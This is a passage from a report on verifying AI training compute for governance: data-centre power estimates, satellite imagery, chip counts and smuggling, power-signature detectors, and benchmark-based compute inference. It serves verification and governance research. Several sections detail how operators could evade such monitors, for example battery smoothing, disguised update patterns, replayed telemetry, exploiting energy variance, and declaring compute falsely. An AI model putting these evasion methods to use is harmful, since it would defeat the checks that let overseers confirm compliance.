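### Chips, separate devices and staff

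Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They divide the task into checking that declared work was what the developer claimed, and checking that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. They propose six sets of checks, which they call layers:

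| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that other states may not trust |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat parts of it | Unsolved technical problems |
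| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Sensors alone would not catch a developer that splits one training run into two and declares them as separate runs, so a verifier would also need to repeat some of the calculations. Suppose the sensors indicate 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a site where the developer declares a single run of 0.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to explain the undeclared half. If it instead declares two runs of that size, the declared total matches the sensor reading, even if the second run continued the first. A verifier could then repeat a small part of the second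 run from its declared starting point. If the results didn't match, the developer might have started the second run from the first run's parameters.

A dishonest developer could try to prepare fake data and code that would pass such a test. Baker and colleagues list detecting these fakes as an open research problem. Verifiers would also need to keep the model secret while checking it and be sure that nobody had tampered with their equipment.

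In principle, a full version of any one of the six layers could verify compliance, and several together would provide backup. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they relied on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and they expect developers to be able to get around the chip and device checks until research makes substantial progress. States could introduce the staff-based checks much sooner, but how well they would work is less certain. Satellite images are only a supplement because they are less robust than the six layers.

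In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing special-purpose devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. This makes the technical conclusion more cautious, but the five-year estimate also depends on governments paying for the work and allowing the devices in.

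Without that cooperation, Harack and colleagues expect states to learn only the broad outline of each other's AI activity, such as how much computing and power infrastructure each is building.

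## Electricity, buildings and chips as evidence of computing

Every operation in a chip uses energy, and almost all of that energy becomes heat that the building has to remove. Anyone who knows a data centre's power draw can therefore calculate the maximum training compute it could have produced. For the largest sites, this maximum is hundreds of times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so many undeclared runs could fit within it.

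### From power to operations

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

compute = power × time × operations per joule

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. The number of operations per joule depends on the chip and on how well the software uses it:

operations per joule = peak speed × share of peak speed achieved ÷ power per chip

If H100 chips run at 40 per cent of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second and each needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including cooling, each chip performs about 2.8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. A 100-megawatt (MW) site could then run about 71,000 chips and perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is 22 times the European threshold and about twice the Californian one.

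A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 9.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity on the same assumptions. Over 90 days, this is an average draw of only about 4.5 MW, enough for 3,250 chips. The 100 MW site uses that much electricity in just over four days.

The 1.4 kW per chip and the 40 per cent of peak speed are round assumptions. A data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), offers a rough check on the power. *Colossus 1*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the site has 340 MW of power for computing equipment, excluding cooling. Its chips are together as fast as 276,000 H100s, which works out at 1.23 kW per "H100-equivalent". The assumed 1.4 kW therefore leaves about 14 per cent for cooling and other losses. Epoch AI normally allows 20 to 40 per cent at peak, which would raise the total to between 1.5 and 1.7 kW and the power needed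 for the 10²⁵ FLOP run to between 4.8 and 5.6 MW. If the chips reached half their peak speed, as the European Commission assumes in its examples, the original 4.5 MW would fall to 3.6 MW.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, opened with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors on 239 MW of IT power. That is 2.2 kW per processor, or 2.5 kW after adding 15 per cent for cooling. Each processor is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

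| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with cooling (kW) | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 989 | 2,500 |
| Chips on 100 MW | 71,000 | 40,000 |
| Compute in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Power for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (MW) | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| The same run with 8-bit numbers (MW) | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The last row accounts for the number format the chips use. Both chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The same run could therefore need between 1.6 and 4.5 MW, depending on details an outsider cannot see.

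### Estimating power from outside

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment no longer fits indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Analysts buy images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on each cooling unit. Drones with heat cameras can help show whether a finished building is operating.

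The number and size of the cooling units give an estimate of the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak ratio of total power to IT power

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI derived the cooling capacity per unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit was equivalent to about 212 MW.

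The estimates are less accurate for some sites. Judging by the specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But the team had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so the comparison is likely to overstate its accuracy. A separate analysis suggests that four estimates in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a larger error. The analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size.

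Public documents help to catch such mistakes. American data centres need permits from local authorities, typically for construction, water use and air pollution. The air permits cover diesel generators and gas turbines, and often state their number and how much power each can supply. Generator capacity is an imperfect guide to a site's power use, because some of the largest sites use far more power than their backup generators can supply. Grid operators sometimes publish information on large new customers. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them data centres.

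Disclosure varies by place, and some local governments put no permits online. Even a complete set of permits would describe equipment rather than computation. The per-model energy figure the EU requires is closer to what a verifier needs, but developers may calculate it from the compute they declare.

Epoch AI then converts power into computing capacity. It usually does not know which chips a site contains, so it infers them from estimates of what the owner bought a quarter earlier. A mistake about the chip type adds to any error in the power estimate. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, sells its own model but does not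 publish it.

### Colossus 2 as a worked case

Colossus 2 is a good test of outside estimates because one was made before the company published detailed figures. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, enough to cool roughly 200 MW of equipment, or about 110,000 GB200 processors. SpaceX later reported 110,000 processors and 210 MW in a stock-market filing. Musk had already posted about the site, so SemiAnalysis may not have relied on images alone, but the chiller count still provided an outside check on the company's figures.

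In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Images of the site were enough to reveal this nearly threefold discrepancy, which was well beyond the method's usual error.

By June the site had grown, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares three estimates of its IT power:

| Evidence | Calculation | IT power (MW) |
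|---|---|---|
| Company filing | 830 MW for servers × 1.14 for other IT equipment | 946 |
| Gas turbines in satellite images | Power available to the site | about 900 |
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | Heat the equipment can remove | about 850 |

Epoch AI adopted a figure of 946 MW for Colossus 2. In November, this made it the second-largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, after one in New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW. The figure comes from the company, so it is not an independent measurement, but the images support it because the cooling estimate is only 10 per cent lower. The images also helped to establish that an expansion described in the filing had happened.

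The chips at Colossus 2 have a combined peak speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, or half that with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the site could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 340 runs at the European threshold. One such run would take all the chips a little over six hours. If the true power were lower by a factor of 1.4, the 90-day total would fall by about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the uncertainty in the estimate is as large as 100 runs at the threshold.

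These figures also measure capacity, which a site may not fully use. Satellite images do not show how its owner divides the work. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so its total would not reveal any one company's training compute even if every chip were training a model.

### Small sites and private power stations

Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach at least 100 MW, and says smaller ones could add up to a significant amount of computing. A site large enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need less than 5 MW. It could occupy part of an ordinary data centre with many other customers, where its extra cooling would be hard to notice. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical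 as chips use more power in less space.

Electricity-grid records omit any power that the operator generates itself. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, estimates that Colossus 1 gets 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from 12 gas turbines on the site. By that estimate, grid records alone would omit 40 per cent of the supply. SpaceXAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, so an investigator who searched only Tennessee's records could have missed them.

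Images can fill this gap because turbines stand outdoors. The original permit for Colossus 1 covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs at one point showed 35. Some were temporary, and the company has since been removing them. As with CFC-11, outside observation revealed something missing from the official documents, though here observers could count the machines directly instead of inferring them from their effects.

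### Counting chips

A data centre needs chips, and few companies make advanced ones. Investigators can therefore compare the number sold with the number they can find:

unaccounted stock = chips sold − chips located − chips retired

The amount of AI computing capacity not yet located, like the CFC-11 bank, is a difference between two large and uncertain totals. *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by March 2026, of which Epoch AI had located 5.2 million. Ignoring the few that owners had retired, 15 million were unaccounted for. By December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. On that range, the share it had not located was between 21 and 70 per cent.

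Much of the uncertainty is in the number of chips sold, because Nvidia does not consistently publish sales by chip type. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts with Nvidia's revenue, uses estimated prices, and divides the total among chip types with the help of remarks in earnings reports. A 5 per cent error in 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, enough for 310 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each.

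Most of the missing chips are probably missing for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and cannot find many small ones. Chips also take about three months to go from sale to use. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold, and most of those chips would still be on their way to a data centre.

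Smuggling is another explanation. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because so little was known. CNAS (2025) also complained that the American agency responsible for export controls had far more work while its enforcement budget was shrinking in real terms.

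Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China, and more than Chinese buyers obtained legally from foreign suppliers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at a little over 460,000. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, which supports the bottom of the range, but the higher figures depend on how much smuggling went undetected.

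Customs records offer some independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, but not every server contains restricted chips, and the gap does not identify the recipients. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government and company records to trace likely buyers, including universities and research institutes.

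Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would give only an upper limit on training compute. At the lowest estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, the chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but they could spend that time answering customers' questions instead of training models.

### Telling training from other work

A power meter close to the chips can help distinguish training from serving users, as well as measure total electricity use. Both involve running data through a model, but training also works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, then updates the model's parameters. These extra steps change the chips' power use in a recognisable pattern.

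In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier that separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then designed 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with other work, and tested the classifier on each family without first training it on examples from that family. It still detected most of them, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest.

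The readings come from the chip's own sensors through software that the operator controls. A dishonest operator could replay readings from an innocent job, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping an external probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished between training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

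Parameter updates were the clearest sign of training, because during an update the chip spends its time moving data and uses less power. The best disguise was therefore to update only a small set of added parameters and surround each short update with ordinary use of the model. A classifier trained only on the other disguises did much worse on this one, detecting between 48 and 88 per cent of cases (a 95 per cent range). Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent.

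Both methods need examples of training and may fail against a disguise that nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of an H200 during permitted work and treated anything different as suspicious. This method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that he tested, with a median delay of three seconds.

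The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate were typical, the 71,000 chips of a 100 MW site would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could reduce the number by responding only when many chips show the same pattern at once, as they would in a large training run.

The recording of permitted work is also a weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one form of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning. The test model had only 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the 200-billion-parameter example, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large cluster.

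### Detecting training from the whole building

Inspectors would probably find it easier to put one meter on a building's electricity supply than thousands on individual chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Their combined power use rises and falls with each cycle. Requests from users arrive irregularly, so they don't produce this regular pattern.

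Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even if that rhythm speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Hourly totals would not show the rhythm.

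The researchers then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only large variations in the work per step were effective. The strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, training this way took 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

The researchers simulated all the power data because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. They had not checked their simulation of ordinary use against a real data centre. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of requests at night, might also have a steady rhythm. Batteries could hide the rhythm from a meter on the building's supply by charging during each pause and discharging during each calculation. Data centres already have reasons to smooth their demand to help the grid, and both Colossus sites have large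 battery installations. An inspector could put another meter between the batteries and the chips, but would need the operator's permission.

### How much work a meter can hide

Recognising training does not reveal how much of it took place. The number of operations per joule varies with the number format and even with the values in the data, because a chip uses less energy to multiply zeros. An operator can exploit this by declaring expensive work, doing a cheaper version of it and spending the saved energy on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much could be hidden in this way:

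hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

They measured the quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If that work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second, its power use can vary by 143 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds 41 watts, bringing the total to 184 watts. Hidden 8-bit work can use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second.

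That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, on top of the declared work. This is possible because the hidden work runs twice as fast in the shorter format and fits into the time the declared work leaves free. The figure is a worst case, and the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which achieve nothing. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than a run of the declared work alone.

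An inspector can narrow the margin by repeating the declared work on trusted hardware. With several further assumptions, including what kind of model the operator might secretly run, the limit falls to 0.059. That result also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet check reliably from outside. The researchers have not extended the calculation from a single chip to a whole site. If the same fraction held for the 100 MW site of H100s, about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unnoticed in 90 days, three times the European threshold.

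### One total for one run or two

The table applies the five tests from the CFC-11 investigation to the three kinds of evidence.

| Question | Power estimated from outside | Chips sold and located | Meter at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training unavoidably produce the signal? | Yes, as heat | Yes, it needs chips | Usually, but batteries can hide the rhythm |
| Can others observe it without consent? | Yes, for most large sites | Partly, from company and customs records | No |
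| Does it convert to FLOP with a known error? | Only to a ceiling | Only to a ceiling | Within a wide margin, tested on single chips |
| Can observers locate the source? | Yes, if the site is large | Often only to a country | Yes |
| Can they exclude innocent explanations? | No, serving users also takes power | No, chips may be in transit or in small sites | Partly, by recognising training |

None of the three can reveal run-splitting, because it changes how a developer groups its work but not how much work its chips do. On H100s, the earlier example's 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 14.7 gigawatt-hours, whether it is done in one run or two half-size runs. At the 100 MW site, that would be 7 per cent of the electricity available in 90 days, far less than the error in an outside estimate of the site's power.

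Even an exact meter could not show whether two periods of training with a gap between them were one run or two. Developers also stop and restart a single run to replace faulty chips, and the total energy does not indicate whether the second period began with the parameters from the first. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their rhythm detector, which cannot determine how large a run is or which run a signal belongs to if a site is allowed to do some training.

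A developer could also place the two runs in different buildings, each needing only 3.4 MW for 90 days, or on chips rented from separate cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari describe a proposal to detect this by having each company classify the work on its own chips. The companies would also have to combine their records and recognise that two customers were working on the same model. If the developer had moved the parameters from one company to the other, a record of that transfer would be better evidence than either electricity bill.

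## What a model's abilities reveal about its training compute

An electricity meter measures the power used by everything at a site, while testing a finished AI model provides evidence about only that model. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so if a developer declares 0.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that performs like others trained with twice as much, the developer may have left some compute out. But developers also get more out of the same compute every year, so an investigator has to judge how much of a model's ability came from compute and how much from better methods.

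### From a test score to an amount of compute

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Over part of the range, each tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by roughly the same number of points. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* puts the gain at about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Most models below that level did little better than guessing. At 12 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute adds only about 3.6 points.

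A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models get almost nothing right and strong ones almost everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how steeply scores rise. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They then relate capability to training compute, F:

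C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. Rearranging the equation gives the compute:

F = exp((C − b) ÷ k)

An outsider does not know b for a new model. If two models come from the same methods, however, b cancels out of the comparison:

F₂ ÷ F₁ = exp((C₂ − C₁) ÷ k)

Ho and colleagues found an average k of 0.168 for three generations of Meta's Llama models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model reaches a capability of 2.00. The developer then declares the same compute for a second model, which reaches 2.12. The formula gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the second model, twice the declared figure.

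A difference of 0.12 is small on this scale, where the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 of each other. The compute estimate also depends on k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between the Llama generations. For the second model, the estimate is 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if k is 0.12 and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if k is 0.20.

The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are used. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than the fitted curves predicted, and lower on one that involves images. An inspector who relied mainly on coding tests would overestimate the compute used to train such models.

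### How Epoch AI has estimated undisclosed compute

Some developers publish neither their hardware use nor the size of their model and its training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its analysts estimate the training compute of such models from benchmark scores. They collect the scores of models whose training compute they know, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and use each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model they are studying. They check whether the estimate holds when they leave out some of the results, and combine it with anything else they know about the developer's resources. For the leading models of 2024, they used only reference models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better, because older models had needed more compute for the same scores.

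Epoch AI applied this method to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare Chinese and foreign developers using data from January 2025. It kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its other estimates.

Epoch AI grades each estimate by how far the true value might be from it, with 90 per cent confidence. The table shows what each grade means for an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

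| Grade | Margin | Range (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 0.15 to 15 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 0.05 to 47 |

All three ranges include the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate from benchmarks alone probably belongs in one of the two wider grades, since the narrowest is for figures that developers have reported or analysts can calculate with few assumptions.

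The curves also depend on developers' own figures for much of the "known" compute. If every developer published half the true amount, the curves would shift by the same factor and no model would stand out. The CFC-11 measurements do not have this weakness, because nobody calibrates the instruments with governments' production reports.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. If that factor is r, then after t years:

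compute needed now = compute needed then ÷ rᵗ

Suppose a new model performs as well as an earlier one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table shows how much compute the new model would have needed, depending on the rate of progress and the time between the two.

| Yearly improvement | After 6 months (10²⁵ FLOP) | After 1 year (10²⁵ FLOP) | After 2 years (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
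| 6-fold | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.003 |

With a reference model a year older, the new model is above the threshold at the two slower rates and below it at the two faster ones. With a reference model only six months older, it is above the threshold at every rate. An inspector would therefore want a recent reference model and would have to know its training compute.

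All four rates come from published estimates. The threefold rate is from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

The sixfold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate from December 2025. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. Their full range is 1 to 50, mainly because they estimated k from only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20.

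The two fastest rates are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper's author looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several levels of ability, fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

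An inspector has good reason to take MIRI's faster rates seriously. They include distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out, and an honest developer may well use distillation, which can save a great deal of compute. The rates also measure how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached, which is the comparison an inspector would make.

However, the rates listed in the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year for different levels of ability, and some of the trend lines pass through only two models. A reader objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were inflating the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of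 2-fold to 200-fold.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives some support to the faster rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold improvement a year, although the newer model writes much longer answers and so needs more compute each time someone uses it.

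MIRI's method follows the most efficient model at each moment, so one compute figure that is too low can make progress look much faster. An early version of the analysis estimated progress at about 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database contained errors for a couple of models. A developer that falsely declared a low compute figure would distort the estimate in the same way. It would appear to have set an efficiency record, and the next understated figure would then look more normal.

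Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives its author's own views, reports published estimates of how fast the compute needed to match a given model falls, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At that rate, matching a year-old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 0.2 to 5 × 10²⁵.

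More data might not produce one reliable rate. Developers differ in the quality of their algorithms and training data, and the benefit of a new method can depend on the size of the training run. The article describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the saving for the far larger runs that regulators care about.

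At these rates, a false compute figure could easily pass for good engineering. A developer that declared half its compute would appear about eight months ahead of its rivals if methods improve threefold a year, and two months ahead if they improve 60-fold. Ho and colleagues think several leading developers are probably within a few months of each other, so an apparent lead of that size wouldn't stand out.

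### A better model with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably also took less compute to train, whereas every earlier GPT model took more than its predecessor. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the earlier trend.

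The scaling formula badly overestimates GPT-5's training compute relative to GPT-4.5's, if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. If training methods had not improved between the two models, that difference would imply that GPT-5 used 28 times as much compute. Allowing for half a year of progress reduces the ratio to about 11 if methods improve sixfold per year, and to a little under 4 if they improve 60-fold. An inspector who trusted the formula would have suspected OpenAI of hiding most of GPT-5's training.

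Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. These methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million.

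A yearly average of gains in training efficiency does not account for a sudden large gain. Someone who knows only a model's test scores and declared compute cannot tell whether the developer used a new technique that cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth or reported only a tenth of the compute it used.

GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of this paid for experiments, which do not count towards the European declaration. A company's declared figure can therefore fall while its total computing grows. The comparison of the two models is also an estimate, because their exact training compute is uncertain.

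### DeepSeek-V3 and two figures that agree

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024, so outsiders could calculate its training compute in two ways. DeepSeek (2024) gives the model 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token. The formula based on model size counts only these active parameters, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion training tokens:

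6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other calculation starts from the stated 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100 but slower links to other chips. At full speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The result of the first calculation is 35 per cent of this maximum. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical for large training runs, so the two calculations are compatible.

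DeepSeek's reported chip-hours would also be compatible with more compute. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. The chips achieved only about 17 per cent of that higher peak. At 35 per cent, they would have done about twice as much work in the same number of hours. A developer could therefore declare half its training tokens, report its chip-hours correctly and still seem to have used its chips normally.

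A larger problem is that both figures come from DeepSeek. If the company had reported half as many tokens and half as many chip-hours, the result would still have been 35 per cent. The agreement shows that the declaration is consistent, just as a country's reported production can match its reported feedstock use, but it is not independent evidence. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but they cannot work out exactly how many tokens the company used.

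An independent check would need records from someone other than DeepSeek, such as an electricity supplier. Satellite images would probably not have helped, because the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reports using for less than two months would need only about 3 MW, including cooling.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that it took 30.84 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million in total and performed about as well or better. If Llama's chips ran at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, its hours amount to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 12 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

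Llama 3.1 had come out five months earlier. Even if the compute needed to match it fell 60-fold a year, matching it would have taken about 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what DeepSeek's figures imply. An inspector would have had reason to question those figures, and some people did doubt the company's account.

The difference also had plausible innocent explanations. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so it may have been an inefficient model to compare with. DeepSeek had developed a more efficient design and did much of its arithmetic in a lower-precision number format. It also trained V3 partly on the output of its R1 reasoning models. Its declared total excludes earlier research and experiments. The scores and declared figures are not enough to determine how much of the difference each factor explains, or whether under-reporting explains any of it.

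### When scores are missing or misleading

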